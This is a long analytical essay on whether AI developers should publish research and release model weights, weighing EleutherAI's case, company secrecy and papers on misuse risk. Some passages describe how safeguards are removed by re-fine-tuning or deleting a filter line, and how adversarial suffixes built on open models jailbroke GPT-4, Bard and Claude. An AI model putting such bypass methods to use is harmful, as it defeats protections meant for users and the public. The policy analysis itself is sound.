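EleutherAI claimed that GPT-3 did more than 99% of its damage the moment OpenAI published the paper. The paper showed that a simple design improves greatly when made bigger, so any organisation with enough money could follow. EleutherAI listed six other large models, from American, Chinese and South Korean developers, as evidence that many were already doing so. It also assumed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the harm. It thought trying to keep the technology from those actors was futile, because they could build or buy a model whatever EleutherAI did.

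EleutherAI did not show a calculation for either figure, and its own history counts against part of the claim. It argued that if volunteers with donated computing could build such a model, almost anyone could. But these volunteers had processors from Google and CoreWeave, and they still needed 21 months from the GPT-3 paper to reach a model a ninth of the size. A spammer or a small extremist group would not have managed that, but after February 2022 they only had to download the model. They may still contribute very little to the total harm, as EleutherAI assumed, but in that case its argument depends mainly on that assumption about who causes harm, and the ease of copying adds little support.

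EleutherAI's members used quite a lot of what OpenAI had published about GPT-3, though EleutherAI also wrote that the only secret about GPT-3 was that it was possible. They could not afford to search for good training settings at full scale, so they chose a learning rate between those OpenAI had listed for its 13-billion and 175-billion-weight models, and they copied the batch size. If OpenAI had announced GPT-3 without technical details, as it later did with GPT-4, a replication would still have been possible but would probably have cost more.

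If a paper can do nearly all the damage, then a laboratory with a dangerous new idea should withhold the paper, and releasing the weights afterwards matters much less. This is an uncomfortable conclusion for supporters of open science. EleutherAI did not have to decide whether to withhold anything when it made the argument, because someone else had already published the paper in question. Leahy and Black faced that choice when they left to found a company, Conjecture, in 2022, and Conjecture decided not to release its models by default.

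### Secrecy and security

OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 partly to give society time to prepare. EleutherAI replied that withholding language models does not fix the underlying weakness, which is how easily someone can fill public debate with falsehoods. It wrote that "security through obscurity is not security" and that researchers need to study attacks in order to develop countermeasures. It accused large companies of security theatre, arguing that they give up little by selling a model through an API and can then claim to have contributed to safety, while troll farms and recommendation algorithms do greater harm. It also repeated Hugh Zhang's comparison with Photoshop, which nobody had needed to ban.

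The maxim about obscurity comes from computer security, where it warns engineers against relying on a secret design, because attackers will eventually work it out. OpenAI had already published GPT-3's design and kept control over who could run the model, which the maxim does not warn against. Publicity also does less good here than in software because, as the EFF had objected over GPT-2, nobody can issue a fix for convincing fake text.

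Leahy's argument about cost is now dated. He told VentureBeat that anyone wanting to produce extremist propaganda would find a troll farm much cheaper and easier than a language model. In the same interview, he said the price of convincing digital content would inevitably keep falling. If he was right, the troll farm's advantage could not last, which makes Zelikman's worry about cheap automated comments relevant again.

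EleutherAI's main answer to all of these points was that control would fail anyway, because others would build equivalent models and release or misuse them. Its claim that secrecy gives no security therefore depends on its earlier claim that capable actors can easily copy GPT-3.

Black and colleagues also argued that people who oppose releasing large models want to keep others from having them but don't propose to stop using the models themselves. The team thought nobody should take that position seriously. They added that companies and governments that can afford to train a large model are far more likely to do large-scale harm with it than a random individual is. This may be true, but a public release gives the model to a very large number of individuals without taking it away from companies and governments, so the comparison with one random individual understates the effect of release.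 The argument better supports release as a means of scrutiny, because outsiders have a better chance of catching abuses if they can study the kind of model that powerful institutions use.

### Whether such models could be catastrophic

EleutherAI's remaining premise was that models of GPT-3's size are not "world-endingly dangerous". GPT-3 had existed for about a year without disaster, so the group was quite confident that a similar model would not cause one either. It saw this as an opportunity for researchers to do critical safety work before models became truly dangerous.

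The year without a catastrophe from GPT-3 was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. People had used the model through a service whose owner reviewed each product built on it. Nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft had been able to fine-tune the weights in private, so the year provided little evidence of what would happen when people could. A model can also enable fraud or harassment without being a world-ending danger. Still, no catastrophe has followed from GPT-NeoX-20B in more than four years, and EleutherAI was right on the narrow question of whether releasing such a model would lead to one.

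It is hard, however, to predict what people will do with a set of weights. EleutherAI's second retrospective describes one case. On 19 July 2021 OpenAI released image-generating models that it had judged safe because they could only draw objects from a fixed list of categories. Within six days, an EleutherAI member had combined them with CLIP, another public OpenAI model, which scores how well a picture matches a caption. The combination could draw almost anything a user described. EleutherAI presents this as a success story, and the result was mostly harmless art. But OpenAI had assessed the image models on their own, and it could not take them back once someone had found a use it had missed.

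*Why Release a Large Language Model?* does not address the case that most worries critics today, which is a model capable enough to help people make biological weapons, and later to help design new ones. The essay *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* concludes that releasing the weights of such models under present conditions would cause a high expected number of deaths. Better screening of DNA orders would reduce the risk, and a much higher level of biological defence could remove it, but neither is in place. This conclusion does not contradict EleutherAI's claim about a GPT-3-sized model, but nobody can extend that claim to later models without testing them.

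### Where EleutherAI said it would stop

In the 2021 post, EleutherAI said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what such a system might do. Black and colleagues wrote that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". They asked anyone planning to release a powerful model or advance the frontier to think carefully about what to release, how and when. Leahy has since said that the group delayed or withheld some of its discoveries while he led it.

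The limit of a quadrillion weights is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3 and 50,000 times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is also far below it. Size has also become a worse guide to capability since 2021, because developers now use better data and further training to get much more out of the same number of weights.

A more useful reading is that EleutherAI would release only models well behind those that others had already built and run without disaster. That was its actual position in 2022. Awkwardly, an open group that follows this rule needs closed developers to go first and find out what is safe. The rule also gives little guidance to a developer whose open model is itself among the strongest.

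The four premises respond differently as models become more capable:

| Premise | Effect of greater capability |
|---|---|
| Some safety research needs the weights | Stronger, because the most worrying behaviour may appear only in the most capable models |
| The paper does most of the damage | Depends on cost and published detail; weaker if few can afford to copy the model or know how |
| Secrecy gives no security | Weaker wherever copying becomes harder |
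| The model is not catastrophic | Weaker, and false above some level |

Leahy predicted to VentureBeat that sufficiently large models would be out of reach for smaller actors, and said he saw no way around it. All four premises favoured releasing GPT-NeoX-20B, but a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen would increase both the need for research and the danger of giving everyone the weights. The 2021 post doesn't explain how to weigh that need against the danger, so people who accept its reasoning can still disagree about whether to release the most capable models of 2026.

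### Doing the research in public

EleutherAI also argues for "science in the open", whether or not a particular model is released. Phang and colleagues compare the practice to open source software, where many volunteers find each other's mistakes. Because EleutherAI's members did nearly all their work in text on a public server, newcomers could search a project's full history and start helping quickly, and people in distant time zones could work on it at different hours. Researchers from other laboratories offered advice about problems they had met themselves. The informal setting also encouraged people to share failed experiments and half-formed guesses, which rarely appear in papers. When members posted a notebook of code for VQGAN-CLIP, an early method for making pictures from text, users produced many improved versions. Some people with little training in computer science were leading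 projects within weeks.

This evidence comes from people who liked working this way, and it has no comparison group. Other factors could also explain EleutherAI's success, such as free computing and the fact that almost nobody else was building open models at the time. The mechanism is still plausible, and the group's openness did lead it to publish useful details. For example, Black and colleagues disclosed a programming oversight in GPT-NeoX-20B's design that they had noticed too late to restart the training. Small-scale tests suggested it made no difference, but anyone who copies the design can now check.

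Phang and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers lost interest and delivered work late or not at all. The second retrospective shows that the problem became serious after the release of GPT-NeoX-20B. Several leaders left for Conjecture, OpenAI and other companies, and the remaining members mostly worked on projects organised elsewhere. EleutherAI had been teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. As the server grew quieter, people had less reason to stay, and members wondered whether the group was over.

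When other laboratories published EleutherAI's ideas first, the group tried to establish its priority by writing up results on its blog and even citing its own tweets, but this did not always work. Phang and colleagues call the lost credit an acceptable sacrifice. Volunteers could probably accept it more easily than a doctoral student who needs publications to get a job.

The most serious drawback appears in their paper under the heading "Not Everything Should Be Public". EleutherAI could not vet conversations as it vetted models, so it relied on community norms to keep people from sharing something dangerous, but those norms have little influence on people who only read. While GPT-NeoX-20B was training, the group left the live record of the run on a public website without announcing it, to see who would notice. The first person was apparently an anonymous user of 4chan, a message board with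 a reputation for trolling. Nothing came of it, and a training curve is not sensitive information, but a group that discussed methods with serious potential for misuse would be open to the same readers.

### Biderman's statement to the US Senate forum

Stella Biderman, who became EleutherAI's executive director, made the case for open research to American politicians in autumn 2023, when Senator Chuck Schumer was holding a series of forums on AI. Her *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* gave less space to catastrophe than the 2021 post and more to science, public money and law.

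Her main example was Minerva, a Google model for mathematics from June 2022. She wrote that it had seen almost no use because Google did not let mathematicians have it. A group of academics had worked with Google on Baldur, a formal reasoning model built on Minerva, and lost access to Baldur when the project ended. EleutherAI was reproducing Minerva in the open at the time, and academics at more than a dozen universities had written to say how this would help them. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts left mathematicians in a similar position in October 2026.

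Biderman also argued that closed models are not safe, because their owners have only hidden the dangers. She wrote that filters on commercial models are much better at making them look safe than at making them safe, and that users can easily get round them. Outsiders cannot examine the training data to see whether a model is inventing an answer or repeating one, and companies sometimes suspend the accounts of researchers who test the limits. These are good reasons to distrust a company's assurances, but they do not show that an open model is safer. Anyone with the weights can remove the filters, and Biderman did not discuss how people might misuse released models.

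Her argument about measurement was stronger. Papers report different scores for the same model on the same test, and she argued that only open evaluation code, data and experimental details can fix this. For example, a scorer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, can check whether the model prefers the correct letter or whether it prefers the full text of the correct answer. In EleutherAI's earlier tests of its own models, switching from letters to full answers raised scores about as much as going from a model with 6.7 billion weights to one with 175 billion.

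She asked the government to pay for computing that public researchers could use, including through a proposed National AI Research Resource. She noted that no American university had trained a language model with 20 billion or more weights, while five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. She also wanted legal clarity on copyright. Every month she spoke to another organisation that wanted to disclose more about its training data but feared the legal consequences, and she said that "all incentives point towards making less open systems". Her account suggests that some companies would publish more if the law changed, whereas the usual explanation is that they keep secrets for profit or safety.

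### From releasing models to studying them

EleutherAI had trained large models because researchers needed them and nobody else would release any. By the end of 2022 that reason had mostly gone. GPT-NeoX-20B had fallen from first place to a three-way tie for sixth among publicly available language models, the largest of which matched GPT-3. In March 2023 EleutherAI announced that it was becoming a non-profit research institute, with Biderman among its leaders and more than twenty regular contributors working full time. It could now turn to the research it had wanted to do with the models, such as interpretability and the study of how models change during training.

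The group presented this change as the plan all along, and its first retrospective, from July 2021, supports that by describing large models as only a first step towards the research. The change also fits its argument for release. Once the public has plenty of models of a given strength, another one adds little for researchers. A stronger one would have taken EleutherAI towards the frontier, where its case for release was weakest and where it lacked the money and staff to compete.

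EleutherAI has kept its commitment to openness since then. On its research page, it describes its work as training and releasing whatever the rest of the field needs to study AI systems, including models, datasets and tools. In August 2025 it ran its first Summer of Open AI Research, which grew out of a conversation about the many people who join the server eager to help but have no research experience. In a May 2026 post EleutherAI called the programme quite successful, although the organisers had little notice and no budget. However, the server is not quite as open to beginners as it was in 2022. EleutherAI now asks people who want to learn about AI research mainly to observe.

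In its current mission statement, EleutherAI calls large models "both highly promising and potentially dangerous" and rejects the idea that employees of a few companies should decide their future. It gives no capability level above which it would withhold a model, but it now lists safeguards for open-weight models, including ones that survive fine-tuning, among its main areas of work. It would have less need for such safeguards if it still relied on its 2021 argument that these models were safe enough to release largely because they were too weak to cause a catastrophe.

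## The companies' case for publishing only part

OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, in 2018, before it had withheld a model or sold a product. It wrote there that it was publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It added that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter does not give competition or lawsuits as reasons to publish less, but company leaders have since cited competition, and outsiders have suggested lawsuits. Each reason applies to a different part of what companies withhold.

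### Dangerous knowledge and the pace of progress

The safety argument is older than the Charter. In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's founding, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it would make sense "to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. He was considering a scenario in which AI improves very suddenly and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one. If OpenAI had published everything by then, someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could build the unsafe kind. Sutskever explained that the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, and that the company didn't need to share the science. Musk replied "Yup", and after he sued the company, OpenAI (2024) released the email to show that he had agreed.

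In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent reports an interview Sutskever gave The Verge when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that at some point it would be quite easy to do a great deal of harm with such models, so it made sense not to disclose them. He expected this to be "completely obvious to everyone" within a few years.

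Less than two years later, Sutskever's view was not obvious to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" (Willison, 2025). Altman was speaking for himself, and he added that some colleagues disagreed and that a new open source strategy was not the company's highest priority. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) also calls OpenAI's old worry about releasing GPT-2's weights "misplaced", although he says it led the company to release stronger systems gradually and learn from their use. These newer principles do not mention publishing research. None of this refutes Sutskever, who was mostly talking about future systems far stronger than GPT-2. But OpenAI has overestimated a danger at least once, and its leaders have disagreed about how open it should be.

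Anthropic, whose founders include several people who led the work on GPT-3, gives a different safety reason for withholding research. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company generally does not publish research that makes AI more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This reason covers even findings that nobody could misuse directly. For example, a cheaper way to train models does not itself help a would-be poisoner, but it means that a model that could help them will arrive sooner. The argument is too broad, because it would justify withholding almost any useful paper, including the one that introduced the transformer.

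### Paying for the research and staying ahead

OpenAI's post about Musk also describes a funding problem. As a non-profit, OpenAI had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. By early 2017 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mainly for computing.

A developer pays to train a model before earning anything from it, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Once the weights are public, any hosting company can sell the model for little more than the cost of running it, which leaves the developer no margin to recover the cost of training. If investors foresee this, they may not pay for the training at all. In that case, GPT-4 would not have been built if its weights had to be public. This is a good argument for a company with no other large source of income. It is weaker for Google, which has one, and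 Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 shows that a developer can publish weights and still try to charge the biggest hosts. The argument also doesn't justify hiding how a model works.

Companies cite competition as a reason to withhold details. Sutskever told Vincent that GPT-4 had taken "pretty much all of OpenAI working together for a very long time" and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. A detailed paper would let rivals skip most of the failed experiments, which can be expensive and are mostly left out of published training costs such as Ai2's for Olmo 3.

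Rivals can also learn from a model's outputs through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This became a reason to withhold a model's reasoning in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning from users. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison quotes OpenAI as citing "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want others to train on reasoning it had paid to develop. As a programmer, he disliked the decision because he could no longer see how the model had handled his instructions.

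Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats distillation as a matter of national security in the company's July 2026 statement on open-weight models. Distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, and he thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. Anthropic also loses customers if the distilled copies are cheaper, so the commercial and security reasons are very hard to separate here.

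### Training data and lawsuits

Companies rarely say they hide their training data to avoid being sued. When Vincent asked whether legal liability was one of OpenAI's reasons, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as it withheld the number of parameters. Sutskever did not reply when Vincent then asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

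Companies can argue that disclosing their training data invites copyright lawsuits. They train on enormous amounts of text from the web, some of it under copyright. Publishing a list of sources gives every rights holder on it evidence for a claim, while a competitor that used the same books and kept quiet has less to fear. Even a company that expects to win would have to pay for the litigation. Anthropic settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Biderman's account of organisations that wanted to disclose more but feared the consequences suggests that the worry is common.

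This argument convincingly explains what companies do, but whether it justifies their secrecy depends on how lawfully they used the text. Secrecy saves a company a pointless expense if its use was lawful, but otherwise it prevents the people the company wronged from finding out.

### Keeping the power to intervene

One reason OpenAI gave for selling access to GPT-3 was that it could cut off harmful customers. OpenAI (2024) described such a case in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. It had worked with Microsoft to detect, study and disrupt several groups of state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. If the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI seeing them.

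This is probably the companies' best argument, because it describes a real event and a clear mechanism behind it. However, OpenAI did not show how much the disruption set the hackers back, and they may have moved to another model. The argument also applies only to the weights. A company could publish a full description of its data and methods and still suspend a customer's account, although a rich enough adversary might then build a similar model. In the same comment, OpenAI accepted that open weights help academics study the inside of models and let people run models on their own devices, and it said the best American AI industry would include both kinds of release.

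### Sharing safety work but not capability work

The Charter's forecast implies a rule of publishing selectively, which Anthropic has stated in more detail. Anthropic separates capabilities research, which makes systems better at tasks in general, from work on training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and from work on testing whether that training succeeds. It mostly does not publish its capabilities research, and says it releases a steady stream of safety research.

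The rule is meant to make safety knowledge spread faster than capability. Every developer, including those less careful than Anthropic, needs ways to control its models, so Anthropic benefits when a rival copies its safety methods. The rule works only if a company can tell safety research from capability research before publishing, and if other developers use what it shares. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the post, Matuschak asked why other laboratories would take any notice.

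Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) partly answers him but complicates the rule. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and it can also turn a base model into an assistant that people will pay for. Other laboratories were certainly interested in it, but in large part for its commercial value.

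Anthropic argues that RLHF was safety research, though it acknowledges that people in AI safety often debate this. Later safety methods depended on RLHF, including Anthropic's own Constitutional AI, in which a model helps supervise training by judging answers against written principles. Anthropic adds that developers will invest more in safety if safety methods also make their models more valuable.

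This shows that RLHF was useful for safety, but a publication rule has to be based on whether sharing it did more good than harm. Anthropic counts RLHF's commercial value as a benefit, yet it would withhold a more efficient training method because the method adds capability. By Anthropic's own definitions, RLHF belongs in both categories, since it makes models more harmless and better at most of what users ask. A company that strictly withheld anything that raised capability would have kept RLHF secret, and outsiders could not have built the later safety work on it.

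Interpretability research is usually easier to classify. Anthropic reports finding a mechanism that seems to drive much of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A safety researcher can use this to study how a prompt changes a model's behaviour. An engineer designing a cheaper type of model could also check whether the new design develops the same mechanism. But the finding isn't a method for training a stronger model, so it helps capabilities only indirectly and probably only a little, and publishing it seems right.

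Scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more computing power and data, are a much harder case. They can help people forecast when dangerous abilities will appear. Anthropic says members of its founding team developed them in 2019 and that the results partly justified training GPT-3. If EleutherAI was right that the GPT-3 paper did most of the damage, then publishing a few measurements can advance capability more than releasing a model does, whatever their authors intended.

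A company therefore can't decide what to publish by subject alone. It would also have to estimate how much a result helps each side and how soon others would find it anyway. It could sometimes publish a finding without the details needed to reproduce it, as OpenAI did when it reported predicting GPT-4's loss, but then outsiders can't check the finding. These judgements are difficult, and the company making them has a financial interest in the outcome.

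### The objection from self-interest

In June 2020, The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* pointed out that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology. Critics have made versions of this objection ever since. Withholding a model's weights and methods may make the world safer, but it also protects the company's income. If a company would act the same way for either reason, outsiders can't tell from its actions which reason it has.

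Some of the evidence for the objection comes from the companies. Sutskever told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping GPT-4's details secret. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its own safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, told Fortune (2025) that competition really governed the company's decisions. Matuschak's main complaint about Anthropic's post was that it never discusses the incentives of the company's founders, funders and staff, which he expected to favour going faster.

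The dispute resumed in July 2026, when Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI and Google joined within days, and Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that refused. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban. He proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. AI Central observed that these proposals "tracked Anthropic's commercial position", because the first two protect the investment needed to train a frontier model. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion that May.

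The usual reply is that a company's argument can be sound even if the company benefits from it. Nobody can recall published weights, whether or not Amodei gains by saying so. The law firm Mishcon de Reya held two compatible views, finding Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible and also thinking that restricting access might favour large AI companies.

Companies can also have self-interested reasons for openness. In the 2016 email, as quoted by VentureBeat, Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI's 2024 comment lists brand, recruiting and outside developers among the reasons companies release weights. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and Palantir, which also signed the letter, works with Nvidia to build custom open models for government agencies. Rejecting arguments because of a financial interest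 would exclude nearly all the companies on both sides.

The reply works well for claims that outsiders can check, but badly when a company says that an unpublished method would be dangerous. Outsiders then have to rely on the company's word, which people reasonably trust less when the company has money at stake. Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI policy at a British think tank, took roughly this view of GPT-4. She told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for not sharing more, but that companies should not make such decisions alone and that independent bodies should examine the risks.

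### Evidence that would separate the motives

A company that withholds something at a loss to itself gives outsiders better evidence of its motives than any statement of principle. Anthropic's best example is the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and chose to use for safety research instead of releasing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and won the public's attention, so Anthropic probably lost a great deal by waiting. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but the account comes from Anthropic itself, and a young company may not have been ready to serve millions of users. Anthropic says it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Its models now lead most independent benchmarks, according to Axios, so its restraint in 2022 is weak evidence about its motives today.

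The loss must be an overall one, because companies also accept some losses in order to earn more later. Fortune (2026) reports data from Zeki, a firm that tracks AI talent, showing that Google DeepMind was losing researchers to rivals. Zeki's researchers think tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. DeepMind might well have accepted losing researchers to keep its methods from competitors, so the departures do not suggest a safety motive. The departures may also have little to do with publishing, since 25% of those who left over the previous year went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, which also keep methods secret.

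Outsiders can also look for withholding that has no plausible safety benefit. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the Financial Times DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others. If the researchers are right, this suggests a commercial motive, because it is hard to see how anyone could do harm with such a result. They also said that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The motive there is less clear, because publishing would have embarrassed a competitor but might also have helped attackers or started a feud.

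A company's decision to publish against its own interest is also useful evidence about its motives. Amodei cites research by Anthropic and another company, AE Studio, on training models in separable parts, which may make open-weight models safer. If it succeeds, customers will have one less reason to pay for closed models. This is a small example, but commercial interest alone does not easily explain it.

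A company's change of policy is weaker evidence of its motives than it seems. OpenAI became more willing to release weights after DeepSeek's success. Critics could say that it was following the market, but a company that cared only about safety might have made the same change, because a rival's release lowers the marginal risk of releasing a similar model. OpenAI's warning that it might adjust its requirements can be read in the same two ways.

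A more direct test would be to offer the withheld material, in confidence, to independent experts who do not compete with the company. If the experts can keep a secret, fear of misuse or of rivals is not a strong reason to refuse them, but fear of lawsuits is a strong reason to withhold at least the training data, because a court might order the experts to hand over what they had seen. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to show more of GPT-4's technical details to outside parties. A public account of what each party saw and what OpenAI still withheld would help show which of its reasons mattered most.

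## The case for withholding the weights of the most capable models

Some people argue that nobody should publish weights above a certain level of capability, whatever their motives, because the weights do the same things whether a company published them to win customers or a non-profit published them to help researchers. They point out that a developer cannot undo a release, that users can remove the safeguards, and that nobody can monitor what people do with their own copies. They also argue that attack is easier than defence in some fields, such as biology, so a capability that everyone has helps attackers more than defenders. Most of them accept that openness has done more good than harm so far, but they expect that to change as models improve.

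### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) make the most detailed case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. The paper has more than twenty authors, many of them from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, and not all of them endorse every claim. They conclude that some future models will be so risky that developers should not release them, "at least not initially". They mean general-purpose models that perform a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as a person or better. They are most concerned about extreme harms, such as an attack that kills tens of thousands of people. They thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached that level, but advised developers to assume that the next generation might.

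A developer that finds a flaw in a hosted model can correct it for every user at once. If the weights have been published, the developer can only release a corrected version and hope that people switch. Many people fail to update ordinary software even when the update would protect them. Safety updates to a model often remove abilities, which gives users who want those abilities, especially malicious users, a reason to keep the old version.

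Irreversibility alone is not a strong reason to withhold weights. Nobody can recall a scientific paper either, and few people think that is a reason not to publish one. Irreversibility matters most when a developer is unsure how dangerous a model is and could find out more by waiting. But while the developer waits, researchers go without the model and a competitor may release a similar one. Limited sharing does not reliably prevent wider release either. Seger and colleagues note that Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and the weights leaked a week later.

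Some safeguards are separate programs that check what a model produces. A user could switch off the filter on Stable Diffusion, the image generator, by deleting one line of code. Developers build other safeguards into the weights by fine-tuning the model, and users can undo these by fine-tuning it again. Reversing them takes about as much knowledge as a graduate machine learning course provides. Giving a model new dangerous abilities is harder, because the user has to assemble suitable training data.

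Published weights can also help people bypass the safeguards of models whose weights are secret. Researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2, to develop a method for generating strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, make a model obey it. The method also worked against GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

A company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model can inspect the data they send, and it can suspend their accounts, as OpenAI did with state-linked hackers. It can't control downloaded copies this way. Running a copy also costs far less than training the model. Seger and colleagues estimate that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while running a 750-word prompt cost at most 6 cents. An attacker looking for one serious weakness in a power grid might need only a few prompts. Hardware has become more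 of an obstacle since then. The largest Llama 2 model needed two processors, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 for Kimi K3, but an attacker with some money can rent them.

The paper also exposes a problem with EleutherAI's practice of releasing only models well behind the strongest. Seger and colleagues write about "highly capable" rather than "frontier" models because a model can fall behind the frontier and still be dangerous. A model that can help someone make a pathogen keeps that ability when a better model comes out.

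Their case is weakest on when a model becomes too dangerous to release. They admit that this is hard to know, partly because developers have often discovered abilities only after deployment. This is a good reason for caution, but a developer could use the same uncertainty to justify withholding almost anything. They recommend a rigorous risk assessment before each release that includes what the model could do after someone else fine-tunes it. They also expect some withheld models to become safe to release once society has better defences.

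### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

The fourth premise needs its own argument, because defenders can download a model too. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to work out whether attackers or defenders gain more from a publication. The attackers' gain depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Publishing the weights as well as the paper particularly helps people who could not have afforded to train the model.

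Like attackers, defenders gain from a publication only if they can use the knowledge and did not already have it. But defenders also need the publication to lead to a defence, which depends on how many people start working on one, whether an effective defence is possible, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Researchers who find a software flaw have good reason to publish it, at least after warning the software's maker. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

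In biology, some viruses are extremely hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still had no vaccine when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. If nobody can develop a defence, publishing a way to make such a virus helps defenders very little and may give an attacker exactly what they need.

A defence can also be too expensive to adopt. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal, but locksmiths called him irresponsible.

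Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which, like locks, are harder to fix than software. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but using it could mean monitoring calls and raising false alarms about real people. Attackers can also adapt to detectors. Grover is a model built to write fake news so that researchers could study it. When its developers removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

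This analysis also challenges two of EleutherAI's arguments from 2021. One was that others would build and release equivalent models anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore the possibility that another group will soon publish the same thing and to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise every group can excuse its own release by pointing to the next one. The advice is sound where a field can agree on a norm. But if the others are certain to publish, a group that holds back loses the benefits of release and prevents almost no harm.

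EleutherAI had also assumed that a small number of very capable actors would cause nearly all the harm. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against "cherry-picking the most capable actors". A government that spreads disinformation may be able to do the research itself, but many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power, so publication helps them more.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that carries a risk of misuse will make security worse "in a significant fraction of cases", and will do so more often than publishing software flaws does. They count only the effects on deliberate misuse and leave out the scientific and economic benefits, so a release that fails their test might still be worthwhile. Seger and colleagues repeat that this analysis is tentative and rely heavily on it, so the two papers should not count as independent support for the fourth premise.

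The framework also implies that the answer differs between fields. A model that finds software flaws may help defenders a great deal if they can patch quickly, while a model that helps design biological viruses may not. Publishing the weights of a general-purpose model releases both abilities together.

### Bostrom on the short term and the long term

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, worried less about criminals and terrorists than about what openness would do to the developers themselves. He wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* in 2017, when most leading companies published a lot of their research. By openness he mainly meant releasing source code and publishing algorithms promptly, so his argument applies to papers at least as much as to weights.

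He thought that nearly any increase in openness would be good in the short term. One person's use of an algorithm does not prevent anyone else from using it, so making it free spreads the benefits at little cost. He was less sure about the medium term. If a law or custom forced companies to be more open, they might invest less in research, but researchers would also duplicate less of each other's work.

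Bostrom's long-term concern was AI that matches or greatly exceeds human ability. Such systems raise what he calls the control problem, which is how to make an AI do what its designers intend. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can stop to build it and still be ahead, but in a close race, a developer that stops would lose its lead, perhaps to someone less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe one.

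Bostrom also saw long-term advantages in openness. Outsiders can help with safety, and their help may be especially useful because developers can deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, which was one of OpenAI's original aims. But it spreads power among more independent actors, and Bostrom worried that this could be dangerous if some technology strongly favours attack over defence. If a destructive microbe is cheap to engineer and too expensive to protect against, each additional person with the technology makes it more likely that someone will release one.

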